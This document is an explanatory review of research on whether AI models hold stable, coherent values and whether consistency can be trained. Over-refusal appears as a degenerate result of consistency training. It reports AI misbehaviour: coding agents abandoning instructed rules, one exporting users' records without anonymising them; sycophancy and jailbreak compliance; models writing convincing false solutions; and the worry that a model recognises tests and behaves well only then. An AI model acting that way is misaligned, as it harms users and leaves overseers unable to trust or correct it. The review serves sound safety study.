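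An agent may also depart from its instructions because its trained values are stable. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a rule that favoured one value over another. Comments in the code contained arguments for breaking the rule. When the rule was to save time by skipping a security check, and the comments contained arguments for security, GPT-5 mini broke the rule more and more often. By the ninth task it did so in all ten runs. When the values were reversed, it rarely broke the rule.

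Saebo and colleagues infer that GPT-5 mini holds security more strongly than efficiency. Claude Haiku 4.5 also moved towards privacy under pressure, but Grok Code Fast 1 moved away from it and exported users' records without anonymizing them. The study covers only three pairs of values, all related to safety. Some of the comments looked like orders, including a notice that auditors had found a critical breach of privacy law. A conscientious employee might disobey an earlier rule after reading that, so part of the "drift" could be a reasonable response to new information.

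### Values in simulated societies

Conversation could change an agent's values as well. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small open model Gemma-4-E4B play about 1,200 characters based on respondents to the World Values Survey. Each character had a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. The characters held about 4,000 conversations on subjects such as retirement ages and unions. After each conversation, the model wrote a summary that the character carried into the next.

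Another language model judged what values the characters expressed. Under a strict rule, only 44.2% of GPT-4o's characters, 44.6% of Gemini's and 32.1% of Gemma's showed their assigned values in their first two conversations. Characters told to be persuasive were especially likely to fail. When the researchers removed personal details such as age, religion and country from a smaller group of characters, GPT-4o's success rate rose to 71%.

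Few characters changed much after that. Between 1.9% and 6.4% drifted under the strict rule, with GPT-4o the most stable and Gemma the least. Atif and colleagues measured drift by comparing a character's first two conversations with its whole history, which averaged about six conversations. Because the first two made up about a third of that history, the method may have missed late changes. The low rates are also weak evidence that the characters kept the values the researchers gave them, since most had not expressed those values to begin with.

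The failures followed a pattern. Many characters who began with traditional values and a balanced position on survival ended up strongly concerned with survival, whichever model played them. A model's own tendencies may therefore affect how it plays a character, just as GPT-5 mini's concern for security remained apparent despite its instructions.

### Whether capability brings stability

Capability seems to help agents keep a goal they are trying to keep. The newer models resisted pressure that misled GPT-4o-mini, and reasoning often helped them notice when they had gone wrong. But several of the newer models followed a weaker agent's bad example. Most of this evidence is about assigned goals pursued over tens of steps.

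The evidence that greater capability makes models prefer to keep their values is weaker. It consists mainly of stated preferences, and larger models may express preferences more clearly without holding them more firmly. Grok 4.3 and GPT-4o showed the strongest preference for keeping an identity but were also the worst at identifying its flaws. A more capable agent might protect its values more effectively but also find more reasons to revise them.

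For now, a model has little control over the changes that matter most, because developers decide how to retrain it. Even if each version's values are stable in use, the next version may have opposite leanings, as Opus 4.7 did in some respects after Opus 4.6. Researchers could test goal preservation more directly by letting models of different capability choose the training data for their own successors. If more capable models produced successors with values closer to their own, even when instructed only to improve performance, that would be much stronger evidence that capability makes values more stable.

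## Can consistency be trained directly?

Developers can train a model to give consistent answers instead of waiting to see whether greater capability makes its answers more consistent. Consistency training rewards a model when its answers to related questions agree, without anyone having to supply the right answers. Most experiments so far have used questions of fact or requests that a model should refuse. Values are harder to train this way because many different sets of values are consistent, and the training has to settle on one.

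### Why ordinary training misses contradictions

Suppose one user asks a chatbot to confirm that MSG, a flavour enhancer, is harmful, and another asks it to confirm that MSG is safe. The chatbot tells the first user not to eat too much of it and the second that it is totally safe. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, to explain why ordinary training doesn't directly reward consistency. In supervised training, a model learns to reproduce an example answer to each prompt. In reinforcement learning, it earns a reward for each answer. Both methods add up scores for individual answers, and no score depends on whether two answers contradict each other.

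Training may reward a chatbot for contradicting itself. Suppose one user believes MSG is safe and another believes it is harmful, and raters give 0.9 to an answer that agrees with the user and 0.7 to one that politely corrects them. Agreeing with both users scores 1.8 in total, while telling both that MSG is safe scores 1.6.

Pres and colleagues propose adding a function φ that scores related answers together. In the simplest version, φ is 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they conflict, and training maximises

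scores for single answers + λ × φ

where λ sets how much consistency counts. If λ is 0.5, the contradictory answers now earn 1.3, while the consistent ones still earn 1.6. Many existing methods get a similar effect more simply. They have the model generate sets of answers, discard the sets that conflict, and train the model on the rest.

Accurate ratings would also remove this contradiction. Raters who knew that MSG was safe would mark down the first answer without seeing the second. Pres and colleagues accept that consistency may emerge from scoring single answers if the training data cover enough cases. But this method is least effective for preferences, because no rater can mark it as a mistake to prefer a kayak to a parrot. If a model also prefers the parrot to a horse and the horse to the kayak, only someone who compares all three answers will notice the cycle.

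### Training a model to ignore irrelevant cues

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, treat it as a form of inconsistency, since the model gives the right answer until the user states an opinion. Their main method has three steps:

1. Ask the model a plain question, such as what 2 + 2 is, and record its answer.
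2. Add a misleading cue to the question, such as a user's remark that they like the answer 5.
3. Train the model to give its original answer to the altered question.

Another version trains the network's internal activity instead of its words. Both questions end in the same text, and the training makes the network's activity on that text as similar as possible in the two cases.

The researchers trained five Google models on questions from three reasoning and science datasets. The smallest model had 2 billion parameters, and the most capable was Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then tested the models on MMLU questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Both methods reduced sycophancy by similar amounts. Training on the models' words did not reduce accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions, and slightly improved it in two of the larger models. Training the models on answers from the much older GPT-3.5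 Turbo generally gave worse results than training them on their own answers.

The same approach works against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests. Irpan and colleagues collected between 830 and 1,330 cases in which a model refused a plain request but answered a disguised one, then trained it to refuse both. On one set of attacks, Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of harmful answers fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the model also refused many more harmless requests that looked dangerous. Averaged over two test sets of each kind, the version trained on words answered 5.7% of attacks and 75.5% of harmless requests, while the version trained on internal activity answered 38.1% and 88.3%.

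These methods can only spread behavior that a model already has. If a model answers a plainly worded harmful request, the training would teach it to answer every disguised version too, so the researchers kept only cases where the plain answer was safe. People also have to decide which cues a model should ignore. For example, a model should ignore the user's opinion when adding 2 + 2, but give it a lot of weight when recommending a holiday.

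This training also does not make preferences coherent, because it compares a model's answers to different versions of one question, and a preference cycle appears only across different questions. The ornament buyer, whose preferences are circular, could pass every test in the study as long as she made the same three choices whatever anyone said to her.

### Letting a model label its own examples

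Internal coherence maximisation compares answers to different questions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with a collection of unlabelled examples, such as solutions to mathematics problems that might be right or wrong. The aim is to find labels that fit together so well that a model can predict each one from the others. In a version of the method for large collections, the steps are:

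1. The pretrained model labels every example.
2. A program finds labels that contradict each other and replaces them with the most probable consistent ones. For example, two solutions with different final answers can't both be correct.
3. The program divides the examples into groups, keeping any that could contradict each other together.
4. For each group, a copy of the model trains on the labels of all the other groups and then labels that group again. The program removes any new contradictions.
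5. The program combines the new labels and repeats the last two steps several times. Finally, the model trains on the result.

Without the checks for contradictions, a model could succeed by labelling everything "true", since each label would then be perfectly predictable from the rest. The checks prevent this whenever the collection contains statements that can't all be true.

Wen and colleagues tested the approach by having models judge whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct, whether answers to questions about common misconceptions were true, and which of two chatbot replies was better. Models trained on their own labels did about as well as models trained on the correct labels, and better than models trained on labels from crowdworkers.

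The success with chatbot replies is the result most relevant to values. The model recovered people's judgments about which reply was better without seeing any of them, presumably because it had learned from pretraining what people like. But when the researchers tested an unusual preference, for poems that mention the sun, the model did no better than chance, because nothing in the examples suggested that the sun mattered more than anything else. The method could therefore help a lot in getting a model to adopt widely shared values, but someone with unusual values would have to tell the model what they were.

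### Coherence as the probability of all the answers together

Qiu and colleagues offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives all of them together:

coherence = log₂ P(answer 1) + log₂ P(answer 2, given answer 1) + log₂ P(answer 3, given answers 1 and 2) + …

A language model's answers depend somewhat on the order in which it reads things, so the order of the questions can matter in practice, though it doesn't in theory. Wen and colleagues' measure is closely related, but it is based on how predictable each answer is from all the others, not only the earlier ones.

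A model's favourite answer to each question, taken alone, may not belong to its most coherent set. Consider Nora and Tomas's three moral questions, about the drowning child, the concert ticket and distance. Suppose a pretrained model always gives one of four sets of answers, with these probabilities:

| View | Must save the child | May buy the ticket | Distance matters | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
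| Nora's final view | Yes | No | No | 36% |
| Tomas's final view | Yes | Yes | Yes | 30% |
| No duty to rescue anyone | No | Yes | No | 24% |
| The judgments Nora and Tomas began with | Yes | Yes | No | 10% |

When the model is asked each question separately, it answers yes to the pond question 76% of the time, allows the ticket purchase 64% of the time, and answers that distance doesn't matter 70% of the time. Its most common answers are therefore the three judgments that Nora and Tomas found hard to reconcile, although it gives all three together only 10% of the time. Their coherence is log₂ 0.10, or −3.32. Nora's final view has the highest coherence of the four, at −1.47.

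The best set of answers to three questions can be read off the table, but a hundred questions have far too many combinations to list, so Qiu and colleagues use a standard technique called Gibbs sampling. The program repeatedly picks a question at random, deletes its current answer and asks the model again, showing it the answers to all the other questions.

Suppose the program starts with the judgments that Nora and Tomas began with, and picks the question about the ticket. Given the answers that people must save the child and that distance doesn't matter, the model's odds are 36 to 10 against allowing the ticket, so it switches to Nora's view 78% of the time. It would have switched to Tomas's view 75% of the time if the program had picked the question about distance, and dropped the duty to rescue 71% of the time if the program had picked the pond.

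Over a very long run, the program visits each view in proportion to its probability. To favour the most coherent view, the researchers can raise every probability to a power β and rescale the results to add up to 1. With β = 10, the program eventually spends about 85% of its time on Nora's view and 14% on Tomas's. But reaching those proportions can take a long time. A run that has reached Tomas's view has only about one chance in 177,000 of leaving it at each step, because it can leave only through the unlikely judgments that he began with. In practice, the result could depend on which question came up first, much as it did for Nora and Tomas.

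### What the theory guarantees

Qiu and colleagues use description length to connect coherence with accuracy. A set of answers with a coherence of −100 takes about 100 bits to encode in a code based on the pretrained model, so coherent sets have short descriptions. Statisticians have long known that a rule with a short description is less likely to fit its training examples by luck.

The guarantee applies to a method that chooses answers by how well they fit N labelled examples, minus a penalty for long descriptions. With probability 1 − δ, the share of questions that it gets right is at least

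1 − √( (2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N )

where G is twice the number of bits needed to describe the right answers, plus about 1.44. Suppose there are 10,000 labelled examples and δ is 5%. If the right answers take 100 bits to describe, the method gets at least 80% of questions right. If they take 1,000 bits, the guarantee falls to 37%. The number of bits depends entirely on the pretrained model, called the prior. If the prior finds the right answers very surprising, the theory promises nothing.

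The paper's main theorem therefore favours the prior that best approximates the process that generates the right answers, and Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model is the best approximation available. They acknowledge that this proves little, because the theorem concerns a lower limit on accuracy in bad cases, and a method with the best lower limit may still do worse than others in typical cases. They also haven't compared coherence with other ways of penalising complexity. For cases without labelled examples, they can only conjecture that the pretraining text plays the same role.

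Their experiments give modest support. A small Llama model with 1 billion parameters answered 100 school mathematics problems. In each of 40 rounds, the researchers showed it its own answers to a random quarter of the problems and had it answer the rest again. Averaged over 100 runs, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% without the use of an answer key. Accuracy on 200 new problems rose from roughly 30% to 40%. Accuracy within a run peaked at 45.9% on average, usually around the twentieth round, but a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop.

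A second experiment tested whether coherence could expose deception. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to groups of about five related mathematics problems, and also false solutions that it was told to make convincing. A much weaker judge model, with 0.6 billion parameters, assigned the false solutions a higher probability than the honest ones. But the honest solutions made one another easier to predict, so a score based on this favoured them. Because GPT-5 wrote the false solutions on request, the experiment doesn't show whether the score would catch a model that had learned to deceive on its own.

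### Coherent values depend on the starting model

In mathematics, coherence is useful as long as the prior leans towards the truth. Many wrong answers are wrong in unrelated ways, so the right answers tend to fit together better. Values may not work like this. Nora's view, Tomas's view and the view that nobody has a duty to rescue anyone are each consistent, and the method selects Nora's only because the model assigns it a slightly higher probability.

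A second model might give Tomas's view 36% and Nora's 30%. If asked one question at a time, the two models would favour the same answer to each of the three questions. But after each found its most coherent set of answers, they would agree about the pond and disagree about the ticket and distance. Training two models to be more consistent could therefore make their values less alike.

The theory defines accuracy as the share of answers that match the right ones. If moral realism is true, the right answers exist, but the guarantee is useful only if human writing already makes them fairly probable. If moral realism is false, someone has to decide whose values count as right, and the mathematics provides no way to make that decision.

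Qiu and colleagues respond to the worry that the method could find a coherent but false set of beliefs, such as an elaborate conspiracy theory. They point out that a pretrained model's knowledge makes most such theories improbable. They also argue that people came to see slavery as wrong because it was inconsistent with the idea of innate human rights. But a defender of slavery could have removed the same inconsistency by denying that everyone has those rights, and many did. Which belief is rejected depends on how probable each one seems, so a model trained mainly on the writings of slaveholders might reject universal rights instead of slavery.

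Developers could instead choose a prior for the system's values. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a model already trained to behave well, so that deceptive answers become improbable and lower the score. But they warn that if this model's values differ slightly from the intended ones, optimising hard for coherence could take a system arbitrarily far from what its developers wanted. The method also requires a model that already has the right values, and producing one is most of the problem.

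There is also some evidence that post-training weakens the link between coherence and quality. The researchers used different Qwen3 models as the prior and measured how well the coherence of eight other models' answers tracked those models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies. As the prior grew larger, the link strengthened most when the prior was a base model and least when it had been trained to be a helpful assistant. LMArena votes reflect what people like as well as what is true, so this is only indirect evidence about truthfulness.

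### Copying the preferences of an assembly

Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly, recorded how the citizens divided over each pair of outcomes, and trained Llama 3.1 8B to divide its answers in the same way. Unlike consistency training, this method takes the answers from outside the model, so it can teach values that the model wouldn't have developed by itself.

However, it doesn't guarantee that those values are consistent. An assembly can face Condorcet's paradox, in which two-thirds of the citizens prefer Cardiff to Bangkok, two-thirds prefer Bangkok to Amsterdam, and two-thirds prefer Amsterdam to Cardiff. A model that always sided with the majority would always have circular preferences. A model that copied the two-to-one splits, answering each question independently, would produce a cycle a third of the time, more often than if it tossed a coin for each answer.

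Real assemblies may rarely divide so neatly. Developers could also avoid the problem by fitting a single set of utilities to the votes and training the model on those utilities. But they would then have to overrule the majority on at least one pair of cities, and the need for consistency alone wouldn't determine which pair.

Another problem is that a language model generated the simulated citizens' preferences, so the assembly's results may have reflected the model's picture of American opinion more than the opinions of Americans. A real assembly would cost more but would avoid this problem.

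### Whether trained values spread

Training on a few thousand questions is useful only if it affects a model's behavior elsewhere. The assembly's influence extended to new questions, but only ones in the same format as the training questions. Changing the writing task can alter a model's preferences considerably, so a model might follow the assembly when it answers a questionnaire but not when it writes a news article or manages a budget.

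*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) reports that some training generalizes much further. In experiments with older Claude models, Anthropic trained a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The model's rate of misbehavior then fell to about zero on a test that put it in fictional dilemmas of its own, even though giving advice is quite different from resisting temptation. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not results on separate audits.

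A likely explanation is that advice comes with reasons. A model that explains why someone shouldn't lie to a colleague may learn something that applies to its own conduct, whereas a model shown only the approved choice in each test case can learn to recognise the test. If so, rewarding a model only for giving matching answers may not generalise far either, because the training doesn't include the reasons why the answers belong together.

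In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Pres and colleagues predict that training on many kinds of consistency will make models consistent in general, as training on many instructions taught them to follow new ones. That is possible, but they haven't tested it.

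### The model that always answers alike

A model can be perfectly consistent by giving the same answer to everything. Pres and colleagues warn that a model might learn to be so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict. *VAL-Bench* has this weakness, since it gives the maximum score to a model that refuses both of two opposing prompts. Using that score as a reward would teach models to refuse.

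Qiu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku respond to 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional prompts, such as a message from someone who had just lost their job, and resampled the answers for 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones. By the end, the model was describing photosynthesis in terms of the "infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The answers had become more alike and easier to predict from one another, but the scientific ones were worse explanations. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the set-up that showed the effect most clearly, and two other set-ups gave less consistent results.

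No published study appears to have used preference monotonicity, the measure that Ajayi and colleagues developed, as a training reward. This would be easy to automate, because a program could subtract points whenever a model chose an outcome less often after the outcome had improved. In the earlier example, where a model weighed seven levels of happiness against saving an alligator, its rate of choosing happiness rose from 0.10 to 0.90 overall but fell once, from 0.60 to 0.40, so the penalty would be 0.20. But a model that chose the alligator every time would have no penalty. Training on this reward alone would therefore favour a model that ignored human happiness over one that mostly responded to it sensibly.

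Developers could add a bonus for the overall rise from the lowest step to the highest. The first model would then score 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, and the model that ignored happiness would score 0. But when the alternative is a devastating asteroid impact, a sensible model should choose even the faintest happiness every time, which gives a flat line and no bonus. To earn a bonus, the model would have to start choosing the asteroid when the happiness on offer was slight.

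A better reward would also have the model compare the steps with each other, and would give the bonus only when the alternative fell between the lowest and highest steps. But deciding which alternatives fall there requires some idea of how much each outcome is worth. Someone also has to put the steps in order. Nearly everyone agrees that more happiness is better, but many people would dispute the order of seven levels of personal freedom or economic equality. The reward would then teach the model its designers' opinions as well as consistency.

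Pres and colleagues recommend combining consistency with an ordinary reward for helpful and specific answers, or limiting how far training can move a model from its starting point. Qiu and colleagues used a similar remedy in their mathematics experiment. They continued to base half of the new answers on the initial round, and fewer runs collapsed into narrow, poor answers. Such remedies make the degenerate solution less likely, but developers must still decide how much helpfulness to give up for a given gain in consistency.

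### Whether to make models more coherent

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar argue that people can't trust an AI agent to make important decisions for them unless its preferences are coherent. Someone who lets an agent manage a hospital's budget can't check every purchase. They have to predict the choices they don't see from the ones they do, and they can't if the agent values a patient's life differently each time the wording changes. Pres and colleagues add that a model would be easier to audit if its behavior matched how it describes itself.

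Coherence makes an agent more predictable, but it doesn't make its values good. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, williawa (2026) argues that current AIs are safe largely because they are bad at conceptual reasoning, roughly the philosophical kind of thinking people need when they can't run an experiment or write a proof. On this account, today's AIs are already somewhat misaligned, but they don't combine their scattered bad tendencies into a plan. Better conceptual reasoning would help them do so, and they could then become coherently misaligned before people had got as much use as possible out of them on narrower tasks, including safety research.

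The essay replies to an earlier one, which argues that developers should improve this kind of reasoning sooner than other abilities. The earlier essay acknowledges that this could make AIs better at scheming, and treats that as a more important drawback than any effect on the pace of AI progress. But it predicts that safety research would speed up more than AI progress. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much each would speed up, which nobody has measured.

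williawa's argument is about reasoning ability and doesn't apply equally to every method of consistency training. Teaching a model to ignore a user's wrong answer to a mathematics question gives it little help in forming plans of its own. The argument bears more directly on a proposal by Qiu and colleagues to let a strong reasoning model work through everything in its pretraining data and find the most coherent set of beliefs. They hope that such a process would lead to discoveries like the wrongness of slavery. A model with slightly bad values could use the same process to work out what those values imply and remove whatever conflicts with them, including its objections to deception.

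Pres and colleagues warn of a related danger. The simplest way for a model to be consistent across very many situations may be to form a general picture of what it is and how people treat it. The model could then more easily recognise when it is being tested, and behave well only then. They still think consistent models would be easier to oversee, partly because a model trained to describe its own behavior accurately might simply report an intention to deceive. That depends on the training covering the situations in which the model would deceive, which are the hardest for developers to find.

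Both sides would learn from an experiment that neither has run. Researchers could take a model with a known bad tendency, such as a mild preference for hiding its mistakes, and give one copy consistency training and another copy the same amount of ordinary training. If the first copy became more honest overall, consistency would have helped its many good tendencies override the bad one. If it began to hide mistakes where it had previously admitted them, williawa's fear would look well founded.
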